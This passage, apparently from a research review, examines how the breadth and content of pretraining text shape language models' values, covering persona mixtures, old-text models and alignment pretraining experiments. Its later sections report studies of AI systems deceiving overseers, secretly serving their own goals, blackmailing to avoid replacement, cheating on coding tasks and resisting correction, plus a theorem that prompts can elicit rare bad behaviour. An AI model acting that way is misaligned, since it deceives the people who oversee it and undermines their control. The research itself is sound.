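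Evidence from running text supports the same conclusion. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports the probabilities a model assigned to text written in a particular character's voice. The opening tokens were much less probable when the prompt didn't mention the character than when it did. The gap narrowed over the next several dozen tokens, as expected if weight was shifting from the Assistant to the character, though the paper calls this interpretation speculative.

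Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied a stricter test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* If a forecaster follows Bayes' rule, their present forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they expect to make after seeing more data. Otherwise they would expect to change their mind in a particular direction, and should already have done so. Language models broke this requirement in three experiments, and Falck and colleagues concluded that learning from context is not Bayesian. Bayes' rule can fail this exact test and still predict averages well, which is what Bigelow and colleagues used it for. The percentages in the table are therefore a rough guide to how context changes a model, but a poor forecast for any one conversation.

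The formula should also fit base models better than assistants. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes a model's personality largely independent of the context, so an assistant is no longer a simple mixture of speakers. In their tests on conversations, base models assigned about the same probability to people's replies as to their own, while assistants assigned a far higher probability to their own text. But Llama 3.1 was also post-trained, and enough context still changed its behavior. An assistant may be closer to a mixture in which one persona starts with most of the weight, as the persona selection model describes it.

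### Variation within and between personas

The mixture formula separates two reasons why a model's answers vary. The model may be speaking as different personas, or one persona may answer differently on different occasions. Suppose that each piece of advice to the teacher gets a score from 0 (certainly stay silent) to 1 (certainly report). The law of total variance states that

total variance = average variance within personas + variance between the personas' averages

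Suppose a model mixes two equally weighted personas whose average scores are 0.8 and 0.2. The overall average is 0.5, and each persona's average is 0.3 away from it, so the variance between personas is 0.3², or 0.09. If each persona's own answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance within personas is 0.1², or 0.01, and the total variance is 0.10.

A model trained on a narrow corpus containing only the first persona would have a total variance of 0.01. Adding the second persona makes the total ten times larger, but the variance drops back to 0.01 once it is clear from the context which persona is speaking. Someone who uses the context can therefore predict each answer as well as before, even though the broader model seems much less steady if the context is ignored.

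This only works if the context identifies the speaker. If the context leaves the persona weights at 90% and 10%, a between-persona variance of 0.032 remains. Kang and colleagues point out that a short list of traits fits many people, so two runs of the same prompt may produce speakers who differ on everything the list left out. For example, "a 50-year-old teacher from Ohio" could easily describe either persona.

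Broader data can also lower the variance between personas. Adding a third persona with an average of 0.5, and giving all three equal weight, reduces it from 0.09 to 0.06. The effect depends on how the new writers' values compare with those of the existing writers.

The size of the two parts also depends on how researchers score the answers. If they score each answer as either 1 ("report") or 0 ("stay silent"), a persona that reports 80% of the time has a variance of 0.16. The total variance for the two original personas is then 0.25, and knowing which one is speaking removes only 36% of it.

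In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models fill in a questionnaire while playing people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD traits, or with no assigned persona. The assigned persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in scores, the choice of model for 0.3% and the wording of the prompt for 0.5%. The remaining 6.8% was variation between repeated conversations under the same conditions.

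The study's design helps make personas look extremely steady in these numbers. On a 36-point scale, the low persona averaged 1.2 and the high persona 29.0, so the variation between personas was bound to be large. ADHD traits also aren't values, and people who hold different values often agree on many questions. The questionnaire also missed some of the change. Over 18 turns of neutral conversation, the high persona's answers hardly changed, but the score other models gave it, based on what it had written, fell by 3.5 points.

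*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports nearly the opposite split for text written by people. Between 72 and 74% of the variance in psychological characteristics was within the same person across different contexts. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the people wrote in many situations while the models repeated the same one. Still, if a base model imitates people well, predicting its answer may require knowing the situation as well as the author it is imitating.

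### A theorem about rare behaviour

The worked example suggests that the right context can bring out even a very rare persona. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a general version of this. They score each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and make three assumptions:

- The model is a mixture of a badly behaved part and a better-behaved part, and the bad part has some weight above zero.
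- The bad part's average score stays below some negative level, whatever text comes before.
- The two parts remain distinguishable. However long a passage from the bad part becomes, its next sentence is still more probable under the bad part, on average, by at least a fixed factor.

Under these assumptions, some text can always make the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad part. The length of text that guarantees this grows only with the logarithm of one over the bad part's starting weight, which is also why dilution did so little in the table. An initial instruction to behave well increases the length required but doesn't prevent this.

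Wolf and colleagues summarise the result as showing that prompts can elicit any behaviour with a non-zero probability. A language model gives almost any sentence some tiny probability, but that is not enough for the proof, which requires a part of the model that keeps behaving badly over a long passage. The theorem would still apply if this part were reduced to a millionth of the mixture, but not if it were removed completely.

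Wolf and colleagues' tests on Llama models suggest that the starting weight of some unwanted traits could be between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. These estimates are rough because nobody can extract the parts of a real model, so the researchers used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins. They also found that the two parts were about five times as distinguishable in an assistant as in its base model. They conjecture that post-training may make an unwanted persona rarer while also making each piece of evidence for it count for more.

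The theorem proves that a certain prompt exists, but not how often anyone would write it by chance, so it is very weak evidence about how a model behaves in ordinary use. A request for a recipe or for help with a letter gives almost no evidence that a malicious character is speaking. A broader corpus may give more personas a non-zero weight, which would make it harder to guarantee that a model will never express a particular value, even if its everyday answers become no less consistent.

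### When a model stops choosing among known tasks

So far, we have assumed that the model only chooses among personas from its training data. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, can do more than choose among the tasks they were trained on when those tasks are varied enough.

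Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on number problems instead of text. Each task has a hidden list of eight numbers. To get an output, the experimenters multiply eight inputs by these numbers, sum the results and add some random noise. The transformer sees a series of inputs and outputs from one task and has to predict the next output. The experimenters varied the number of different tasks in the training data.

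A transformer could solve these problems in two ways. It could apply the mixture formula, which weights each training task by how well it fits the examples. This is the best method for tasks seen in training, but it does badly on new ones. Or the transformer could use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the eight hidden numbers directly and works on new tasks too.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the mixture. As the number of tasks grew, their predictions moved toward ridge regression, with a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Just below the threshold, training on more examples of each task made the transformers rely more on the tasks they had trained on. Above it, more examples made them better at new tasks, even though the mixture would have achieved a lower training error.

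If something similar happens with values, the simple mixture picture is too restrictive. A mixture can only reweight the personas it contains, so if their average scores are 0.2 and 0.8, no context can produce an average of 0.95. A model above the threshold could work out a position that no author in its training data held, such as an unfamiliar combination of religious and political commitments. Kang and colleagues' integral can allow for this by including every possible persona, but then nobody could list the personas by reading the corpus.

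Crossing the threshold could also make models more predictable in two senses. Models would agree more with each other, because two transformers trained on different sets of tasks learn different lists below the threshold but should both approach ridge regression above it. Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on many tasks closely resembled one trained on an unlimited supply. Foreseeability from data would also improve, since a forecaster would need to know the general pattern behind the tasks but not which ones the developers included.

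Researchers disagree about why the change happens and whether it lasts. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. A list of known tasks gets longer with every task added, while the general method stays the same size. They found that transformers tend to learn the general method early and drift toward the list later in training. The drift takes much longer when there are more tasks, but they detected it even at high task diversity, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues had reported. Networks with wider layers also relied more on the list.

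*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) instead proposes a critical level of diversity above which a model never goes back to memorising. Its evidence comes from Markov chains, sequences in which each item depends on the one before. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which test error rises during training with 10 tasks but falls steadily with 100. There is therefore good evidence that diversity favours the general method, but it is unclear whether this holds for very large models with long training, which have far more capacity to memorise.

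There are also good reasons to doubt that values work like regression tasks. The hidden numbers in those tasks all came from one bell curve, so there was a general method to discover. Human values cluster in traditions with their own long histories, and no known formula derives the rest of someone's outlook from a few of their opinions. Remembering what each community believes might be the best a model can do. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks, so nobody can say which side of the threshold a language model is on.

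Even in regression, more variety doesn't always help. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived the exact error of a simplified transformer. Adding training tasks reduced the error when the test tasks varied in the same ways as the training tasks, but could increase it when the test tasks varied mainly in ways that the training tasks hardly did. Their measure of this mismatch also predicted on which tests a small standard transformer would do worst, with a rank correlation of 0.99. If values behave similarly, adding thousands of authors who disagree mostly about party politics might make a model worse at working out the views of someone whose main concern is ritual purity.

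## What values do models learn from narrow or one-sided corpora?

If a base model is roughly a mixture of the people who wrote its training text, a narrow corpus should give it a small range of values, and someone who has read a fair sample of that corpus should be able to predict them. Several groups have come close to testing this by training models only on text from before a certain date.

### Models trained only on old text

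*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The corpus is narrow in period but varied in subject, with text from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. It also contains opposing views on empire, religion and votes for women.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on a narrower corpus of 54 billion tokens dating from 1700 to 1913. Books from Harvard Library's collections supplied 97.7% of the tokens, so the corpus is mostly what one wealthy university chose to keep.

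Both teams say that their models reflect the outlook of their sources, but neither measured whether they do. Both also found it hard to keep later text out. The Harvard catalogue sometimes dates a journal by the year its first volume appeared, so volumes from decades later ended up in TypewriterLM's corpus. Luo and colleagues traced two of the model's answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to such volumes. Such leaks seem rare. In their tests of several old-text models, none gave even a loosely correct account of more than 0.9% of the events after its cutoff. But they warn that later social values could also leak in, and that these are much harder to detect than a date.

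Post-training can also introduce modern values. Talkie's developers took their first example conversations from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. They then used one Claude model to judge talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this made its behaviour less true to the period. The chat version's values are therefore partly modern, so the base model is better evidence of what talkie learned from the old text.

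Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, came closest to testing whether people can foresee talkie's values. They turned 12 questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences. One was about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support the household. They asked 240 people in Britain and the United States to predict whether a model would call each situation good, bad or neither, and why. Half the participants predicted the answers of talkie's chat version, and half predicted those of GPT-5.5. Each person had up to three guesses per sentence, with feedback. The best guesses averaged 4.27 out of 5 for talkie and 4.43 for GPT-5.5.

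People who knew little about talkie's corpus beyond its date could therefore learn to predict its verdicts almost as well as a modern model's. Their initial expectations were less accurate. Their rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale after they used talkie, which suggests that its verdicts were harsher than they had expected.

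The experiment can't show how consistent talkie's answers are, because Yakura and colleagues chose one answer per sentence as the target, favouring the position talkie took most often and leaving out answers that nobody could be expected to guess. Participants did notice that talkie's answers were incoherent, endorsing equality in the abstract but judging particular groups unequally. This may be a weakness of a fairly small model, or it may accurately reflect the same incoherence in the writers in its training data.

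### Prejudice with and without a prompt

In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three much smaller models, with 47, 107 and 349 million parameters, on about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. Most documents are issues of newspapers and other periodicals, and nearly four fifths of the text comes from one digital library.

Kocur prompted the two larger models with the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", a phrase from the period. The 107-million model continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The 349-million model wrote in the style of a population study, with invented figures that contradicted each other. It put 700,000 foreign Jews in the province and, a few lines later, only 82,000 Jews in total.

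Kocur also collected 2,577 continuations that the largest model generated from neutral openings, which were taken from documents that mention no national, ethnic or religious group. Such a group appeared in 320 of the continuations, or 12.4%. Kocur read 32 of these 320 passages and judged 3 to be prejudiced. If that sample is typical, about 1% of all the continuations are prejudiced, but the sample is so small that the true figure could be roughly 0.4% to 3%.

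The mixture account explains this gap easily. Many writers who chose such a heading had already decided that Jews were a problem, so the phrase is strong evidence about who is writing. A neutral opening gives almost no such evidence. The model can readily write prejudiced text, but few of its unprompted passages contain any. The comparison is loose, however, because the heading produced only one published passage per model.

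A historian of the Polish press could have foreseen that the model would produce antisemitic text. The 1% would have been much harder to forecast, and it also depends on who is counting. Kocur had five modern AI models apply the same written definition of prejudice to 301 passages from an earlier version of the screen. The strictest found prejudice in 39.9% of them and the most lenient in 6.3%. (The pattern isn't peculiar to Europe. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a model trained on Classical Chinese reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.)

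Models trained on old texts also respond fluently to matters that the texts' writers never faced. When Kocur gave the largest Polish model an unfinished sentence about Poland joining the European Union, it completed the sentence with the year 1669 and described a union of royal houses. Similarly, a model trained on nineteenth-century school stories might treat the teacher's dilemma as a question about discipline, because many of the stories' writers wouldn't have called harsh treatment of pupils bullying. A narrow corpus may limit which moral problems a model recognises, as well as which answers it gives.

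### Can a broad model imitate a narrow one?

Modern corpora also contain old text, so a user could ask a broad model to write like someone from 1900. If it does this well, it can already produce much of what a period model can.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 866 questions built from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question specifies a setting or a speaker, and most have answers taken word for word from the texts. For example, one asks how the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu, in 1922, would have judged the British politician Thomas Macaulay's importance to the rise of Western education in India. Basu credited Indians themselves. One of the wrong answers, from an 1882 colonial government report, credits Macaulay. Both answers are authentic to the period, so a model can't choose between them just by sounding old-fashioned.

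The result depends on how the researchers score the models. In one version of the test, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to right and wrong answers. On questions that call for a passage in a particular voice, talkie's base model ranked the right answer highest 24.9% of the time. Its "modern twin", which has the same architecture and training compute but was trained on web pages, did so 13.6% of the time. The data is the only planned difference, so this is good evidence that a period corpus helps. It is weaker evidence about outlook, because the wrong answers include modern imitations. Underwood and colleagues point out that a model trained on recent text may rank these higher for their style alone.

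When the models had to write their own answers, those trained on broad corpora scored much higher. On a scale where authentic passages average 90, the chat version of talkie scored 32.9 for writing in a given voice and GPT-5.6 scored 71.7. GPT-5.6 is a far more capable model, so these scores are weak evidence about which corpus is better, but they show that a model trained on a broad corpus can still write in voices from the past fairly well. The models also used the details about the speaker. GPT-5.4's score fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when the researchers shuffled the descriptions so that each question came with the wrong one.

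The imitations still tended towards caricature. Characters said "thee" and "thou" where characters in real period writing wouldn't have. Women became exaggeratedly pious, which is an error about values. A broad model may have learned how people in 1870 differed from people today but exaggerate the difference, because the difference is what makes a passage seem old.

Kocur's work suggests that smaller base models need examples more than instructions. Polish print of the period often used an older spelling for a large group of words. Bielik, a modern Polish model with about 1.6 billion parameters, used the newer spelling 97% of the time even when the prompt introduced the text as a 1905 newspaper in the old orthography. After four real passages in the old spelling, that share fell to 45%, and the largest period model's share fell to 3%. Spelling is much simpler than a moral outlook, but the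 pattern fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a rare persona dominates only after enough text that sounds like it.

### Training one model on separate subjects

Old text differs from the web in so many ways that it is hard to say which differences matter. Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, instead started from one broad base model, Llama-3-8B, and continued its pretraining on separate subjects. They made 11 versions, each trained on a further 68.6 million tokens from one to three collections, such as US court opinions, biomedical papers, classic literature or programmers' forums.

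They gave each version a 1,000-item questionnaire that scores five personality traits from 1 to 5: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These traits are not values, although agreeableness is related to concern for other people.

The differences were small, with every version averaging between 2.75 and 3.46 on every trait. The widest gap was in conscientiousness, between the version trained on biomedical papers and Wikipedia (3.46) and the one trained on classic literature and Wikipedia (2.93). A model that chose among the five options at random would average 3.00, with a standard deviation of 1.41 from item to item. Llama-3-8B itself averaged between 3.07 and 3.33, with standard deviations between 1.32 and 1.44. Its answers therefore look much like random choices, and it is doubtful that the questionnaire measured a personality at all. The gap in conscientiousness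 is probably too big to be pure chance, but only one model was trained on each mixture of texts, so the gap could reflect a quirk of a single training run rather than the subject matter.

Wang, Zhuang and Liu argue that features of the language in a corpus cause these traits, and that developers could use them to engineer a model's personality. For example, they link commands ("Fix the syntax error") to extraversion. But the corpus with by far the most commands, a mixture of mathematics and scientific papers, produced a version that scored 2.99 on extraversion, well below the original model's 3.33. They explain this by the friendly "we" of mathematical writing. That may be right, but with five features and only 11 models, it is easy to find some explanation after the fact. The traits are foreseeable only if a rule also works on a corpus that wasn't used to devise it.

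Two pairs of versions happen to differ in breadth but not in number of tokens. One pair compares court opinions alone with court opinions plus philosophy, and the other compares classic literature alone with classic literature plus Wikipedia. In nine of the ten comparisons (two pairs, five traits), the version with the extra source gave more widely spread answers. On openness, for instance, the standard deviation rose from 1.09 to 1.41 when philosophy was added to the court opinions. The spread mostly rose towards the level of both the original model and random guessing, so the broader mixtures may have changed the original model less rather than widened its range.

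### Politically one-sided data

A corpus can also be broad in most respects but lean to one side politically. The correlation of 0.88 that Ceron and colleagues found between the political positions in training data and those of models is an average over three model families, Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. They measured the models' positions with 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires, each worded in many ways. The table gives the results for each family.

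| Training data | Model | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation between data and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (pretraining) | Olmo 3 base | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 (midtraining) | Olmo 3 base | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb (pretraining) | Falcon2 | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile (pretraining) | Pythia | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Example conversations (post-training) | Olmo 3 after fine-tuning | 6.28 | 0.96 |
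| Preference pairs (post-training) | Olmo 3 after preference training | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The true imbalance may be larger, because in a test on news articles the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

These correlations are weaker evidence of predictability than they appear. The positions in the four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a forecaster who read the wrong model's corpus would have done about as well. The study shows that models trained on the web tend to share the web's opinions, but not that studying a particular model's data makes its opinions easier to predict.

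Pythia, the model with the most one-sided pretraining corpus, matched its data worst. Its correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant, and it leaned slightly towards restricting migration, even though its corpus, the Pile, took the same side as the other corpora on every issue. Pythia also gave many invalid answers, so the mismatch may reflect its trouble with questionnaires more than what it learned. A better test would focus on issues where the corpora differ, such as foreign and economic policy. On both, the positions in Olmo 3's data differed significantly in strength from those in the other two pretraining corpora. But three models are too few to show whether models pick up such differences from their data.

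Agreement between models calls for caution because their corpora are so similar. Levine and colleagues note that nearly all modern models are trained on web text, directly or through text that other models wrote. If these models share an outlook, it could be a general result of learning from human language or a peculiarity of this one source. Models like talkie are among the few that could help distinguish these explanations.

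A two-to-one imbalance should also affect a model's default values much more than the range of values it can express. Right-leaning documents make up 2.2% of the sample from Dolma 3, which would be billions of tokens if they are of average length. In the mixture formula, dilution on this scale barely limits what a prompt can draw out. Leaving a group out altogether limits it far more. No prompt can get TypewriterLM to reproduce accounts of life under a welfare state, though the model might derive a position on the subject from the arguments of 1913.

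### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of breadth. Talkie's corpus differs from the web in period, subject matter and legibility. In Levine and colleagues' tests, models learned 30% as efficiently from old books transcribed by conventional scanning software as from the same books transcribed by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The versions of Llama-3-8B differ in subject and style, and Ceron and colleagues observed existing models without changing their data.

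A literature search found no experiment that varies the breadth of pretraining text while keeping its size fixed and then measures the model's values. *Facts in Stats* (2025) comes close, since it trains models from the same starting point on datasets that differ only in diversity, but it measures how well they learn facts. That is a poor guide to how they learn values, because varied descriptions of a fact all support the same answer, while different authors may support opposite answers to a moral question.

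This gap matters because the existing evidence fits several explanations. If a model trained on a large, varied corpus gives steadier answers than one trained on a small, narrow corpus, the reason could be the breadth of the text. It could equally be the amount, if more text made the model better at understanding the question. A developer needs to know which when choosing between another trillion tokens of similar web pages and a trillion tokens from neglected communities.

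The public collection of talkie models includes the web-trained twin, so anyone could run part of a better test by giving the two base models the same unfinished dilemmas and comparing the endings to see how much the source of the text matters. Testing breadth would take a third model, trained on the same number of tokens, half from old print and half from the web.

Suppose the teacher reports the bully in 30% of the old-text model's endings and 60% of the web model's. If values simply mix, the third model's rate should be about 45%. A page of prose from 1900 should move it close to 30%, and a page from a recent website close to 60%. If the rate were 58% instead, or if small changes of wording shifted it more than they shifted either of the other models' rates, then breadth would have had an effect that nobody could have predicted by combining the results from the two corpora.

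## Can chosen text added to a broad corpus settle a model's values?

Nobody has published that mixing experiment, but several groups have tried something simpler. They keep a broad corpus and add a small amount of text written to teach particular values. If post-training selects a persona the model already knows, a developer could write the desired persona into the corpus before pretraining. Anyone who knew what the developer had added could then predict the model's default values, however varied the other 99% of the text was.

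### Adding text about AI systems

Web text includes a lot about AI, from film plots about murderous computers to technical papers on how an AI might deceive its makers. A model learning to speak as an "AI assistant" may draw on these portrayals. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that text about misaligned AI makes models misaligned. A misaligned model works against the people in charge of it, for example by lying to them or avoiding shutdown.

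*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compares four models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of English web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model had the ordinary corpus. For another, the researchers removed the 9% of the pretraining data that matched a list of AI-related terms and replaced it with repeats of other documents. The other two had the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI takes the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

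They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. Language models had based the added documents on 2,671 of these scenarios, writing about 2,800 documents per scenario for each side. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. "At the end" means the documents appeared only in an extra billion tokens after midtraining, where they made up half the text.

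| Training text | Base model, matched scenarios | Base model, textbook scenarios | After post-training, matched scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

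Choosing at random would give 50%, so the ordinary base model had only a weak preference, and adding documents about misaligned AI throughout training only brought it to an even split. Adding documents about aligned AI had a much larger effect. Someone who knew about those documents and always predicted the aligned action would have been right 91% of the time on the matched scenarios and 94% on the textbook ones.

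Timing mattered as well as quantity. Half a billion tokens of synthetic text added at the end of training had a larger effect on the base models than ten times as much text spread throughout training.

Removing text about AI worked less well than adding good examples. The filtered model's answers to a personality questionnaire were also closer to random, which Tice and colleagues attributed to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. Filtering removes some bad examples but gives the model little basis for any particular default.

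### What survived post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, with over two million example conversations and about 260,000 preference pairs. The aligned documents still helped afterward, but less than before. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with aligned documents throughout chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

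The model that had read about misaligned AI throughout training misbehaved less than the ordinary one (27% against 35%). Anyone forecasting from its corpus would have expected the opposite. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Adding the same documents at the end left the model worse behaved than the ordinary one, as expected. With only one training run per condition, it is hard to tell whether the unexpected result is due to timing or chance.

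The post-training was also a fairly weak test, because its safety examples mostly covered users' requests for toxic or dangerous material, while the scenarios were about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. Better post-training might have closed the gap. The finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant, which was trained without the added documents, chose the misaligned action in only 15% of the matched scenarios. Ordinary methods can therefore reach about the same level, although Olmo 3 had far more pretraining text and longer post-training.

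The documents changed a narrow set of values. The base models barely differed on the five standard personality traits. The models trained on aligned documents scored lower on manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of that difference.

The kind of document mattered too. Marks and colleagues had recommended adding stories about well-behaved AI, and Tice's team tried this by rewriting public-domain fiction, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These stories had much less effect than the scenario documents, even though they contained more tokens than those used in midtraining. Many of a story's words describe scenery and other characters, so stories may teach less about the AI per token. The scenario documents also had the advantage of resembling the test far more closely.

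None of the added text protected the models from emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. The model trained on text about aligned AI recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Its good default behavior had persisted through further training on harmless multiple-choice questions and computer code, but training on a modest amount of harmful advice undid it.

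### Do the effects reach realistic tasks?

The scenarios resemble the added documents, so good scores on them could reflect a narrow lesson about what AIs do in stories of this kind. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used Tice's documents to test whether the lesson extends beyond such stories. The researchers started with a model the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, that had finished ordinary pretraining. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens about aligned AI and another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and left a third unchanged. All three then received reasoning training through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering, but no safety training.

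On Tice's multiple-choice scenarios, the copies scored in the expected order. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook scenarios. On tests that resembled ordinary conversations, the copies trained on text about aligned and misaligned AI usually scored about the same, with two exceptions. The aligned-AI copy was less willing to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it, and the misaligned-AI copy did better on a set of hard questions about human well-being. When the models worked as agents on longer tasks, with chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding problems, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

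Models trained with either kind of document were at least as well aligned on every conversational test as the model trained without them. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model, whichever choice the AI in them made. If so, counting the good and bad examples would have been the wrong way to forecast the model's alignment.

The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. In both, training on the documents changed the models' answers to questions that resembled those documents. Only OpenAI tested behaviour far from the documents, and there the effect mostly disappeared. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern for harmful fine-tuning, whose effect weakened with distance from the training data. But OpenAI's models also differed in size and went through reinforcement learning, and OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have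 been too few or may have been added too late. The experiment is good evidence that this particular method doesn't settle a reasoning model's values, but weaker evidence about text present from the start of training.

A small experiment on a different value shows that later training can easily undo a late addition. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose compassion for animals because ordinary alignment training rarely addresses it. They trained Llama 3.1 on about 3,000 synthetic reports that presented animal welfare as something competent institutions routinely consider. The model scored 77% on their 26-question test of reasoning about animals, against 40% for a model trained on questions and compassionate answers. The comparison is uneven because the first model trained on 5.1 million tokens and the second on 0.19 million. The first model's advantage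 disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

Tice's aligned models kept their advantage through far more post-training than that, but they were also trained on at least a hundred times as much chosen text. The amount of text could plausibly explain the difference, though nobody has varied it while keeping the value and the test the same.

### Writing the Assistant into pretraining

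Tice's documents describe AI systems in the third person. In Synthetic Persona Pretraining, Minder and colleagues instead added comments on the corpus, written in the voice of the future Assistant, from the first token of training.

They began with a constitution, a written statement of values with 35 articles on dignity, harm, honesty, relationships, well-being and the use of power. They then used a classifier to find harmful documents in a 500-billion-token corpus, and added a random selection of harmless documents with the same total length. The two sets together made up about 10% of all documents. The classifier was very cautious, and a stronger model classified 61% of the documents it checked in the most severe category as benign. The Assistant therefore commented on plenty of ordinary text.

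For each selected document, a language model read the text up to a random point and wrote a short first-person reflection based on the constitution. If a forum post described a teacher who kept quiet about a friend bullying pupils, for example, the model might write that the silence protects the friend and harms the pupils, and cite the constitution's articles on abuse of power and on children. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text.

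A special marker comes before each reflection. The model learns to write as the Assistant after the marker, but not to produce the marker itself. The training procedure also hides the reflection from the rest of the document, so the model learns to continue the forum post as if the reflection weren't there. The reflections therefore change almost nothing about how the model learns the other voices in the corpus.

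The last step, persona binding, attaches the new persona to the Assistant that users will meet. Minder and colleagues post-trained each model on 300,000 conversations. The language model that had written the reflections also wrote the Assistant's replies, again following the constitution, and the same marker preceded each reply.

### Five versions of the same model

The researchers trained five versions at each of two sizes, using the same underlying corpus and post-training:

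- a plain version with no reflections
- a filtered version that did not learn from the harmful documents
- a first-token version with reflections throughout pretraining
- a midtraining version with the same reflections only at the end
- a version with reflections both throughout and at the end

To test whether the models followed the constitution, the researchers wrote 678 scenarios, each with four options, only one of which complied with it. In one scenario, a healthy 25-year-old has passed every screening and decided to give a kidney to a stranger. The donor's brother is uneasy and is helping with the paperwork. Under the constitution's article on autonomy, the right option is to complete the forms. The other options delay the operation or pressure the donor.

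At the larger size, 3 billion parameters, the first-token version chose the right option 66.7% of the time and the plain version 55.2%. These scores also measure foreseeability, since they are the share of the model's choices that someone would predict correctly from the constitution. The constitution already predicted the plain version's choices fairly well, probably because most of its articles express widely shared values and because that version had also been post-trained on constitution-based replies. Adding reflections only during midtraining had little effect.

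The risk dilemmas came from an existing collection that the training did not target. In one, an AI discovers that someone fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report it or hide it to keep the drug available. The first-token version chose the risky action 18 percentage points less often than the plain version, while the midtraining version did no better than the plain one. The exception was dilemmas about resisting human correction, where the plain version behaved best. This may be because the constitution has no article about an AI accepting correction.

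Minder and colleagues also used the models' choices to rank 16 values. Both versions with early reflections put truthfulness and justice at the top. The other three favoured learning and creativity, which the constitution never mentions. To compare the rankings with the constitution, the researchers had another model sort the values into three tiers of importance. For pairs of values in different tiers, the two early versions matched the tier order 75% and 65% of the time, and the other three matched it 28 to 32% of the time. With only 16 values, none of these scores differs significantly from chance on its own, but the gap between the two groups is large.

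The early versions also agreed more with six commercial and open models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This may reflect convergence on sensible values or a shared source, since the team modelled its constitution closely on Anthropic's.

All these results describe leanings in the models' probabilities more than answers a user would see. In the constitution test, the small models picked the first option about 95% of the time when asked to choose a letter. The researchers cancelled this bias by rotating the options and adding up the probabilities for each one. This is a reasonable way to detect a preference, but a model is very unsteady if its visible answer depends on the order of the options.

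### Two sizes and one kind of post-training

The advantage of early reflections grew between the two sizes. The table gives the first-token version's lead in percentage points.

| Lead of the first-token version | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Over midtraining, risk dilemmas | about 4 | 19 |
| Over midtraining, hardest constitution scenarios | about 7 | 14 |
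| Over the plain version, risk dilemmas | about 2 | 18 |
| Over the plain version, hardest constitution scenarios | about 6 | 18 |

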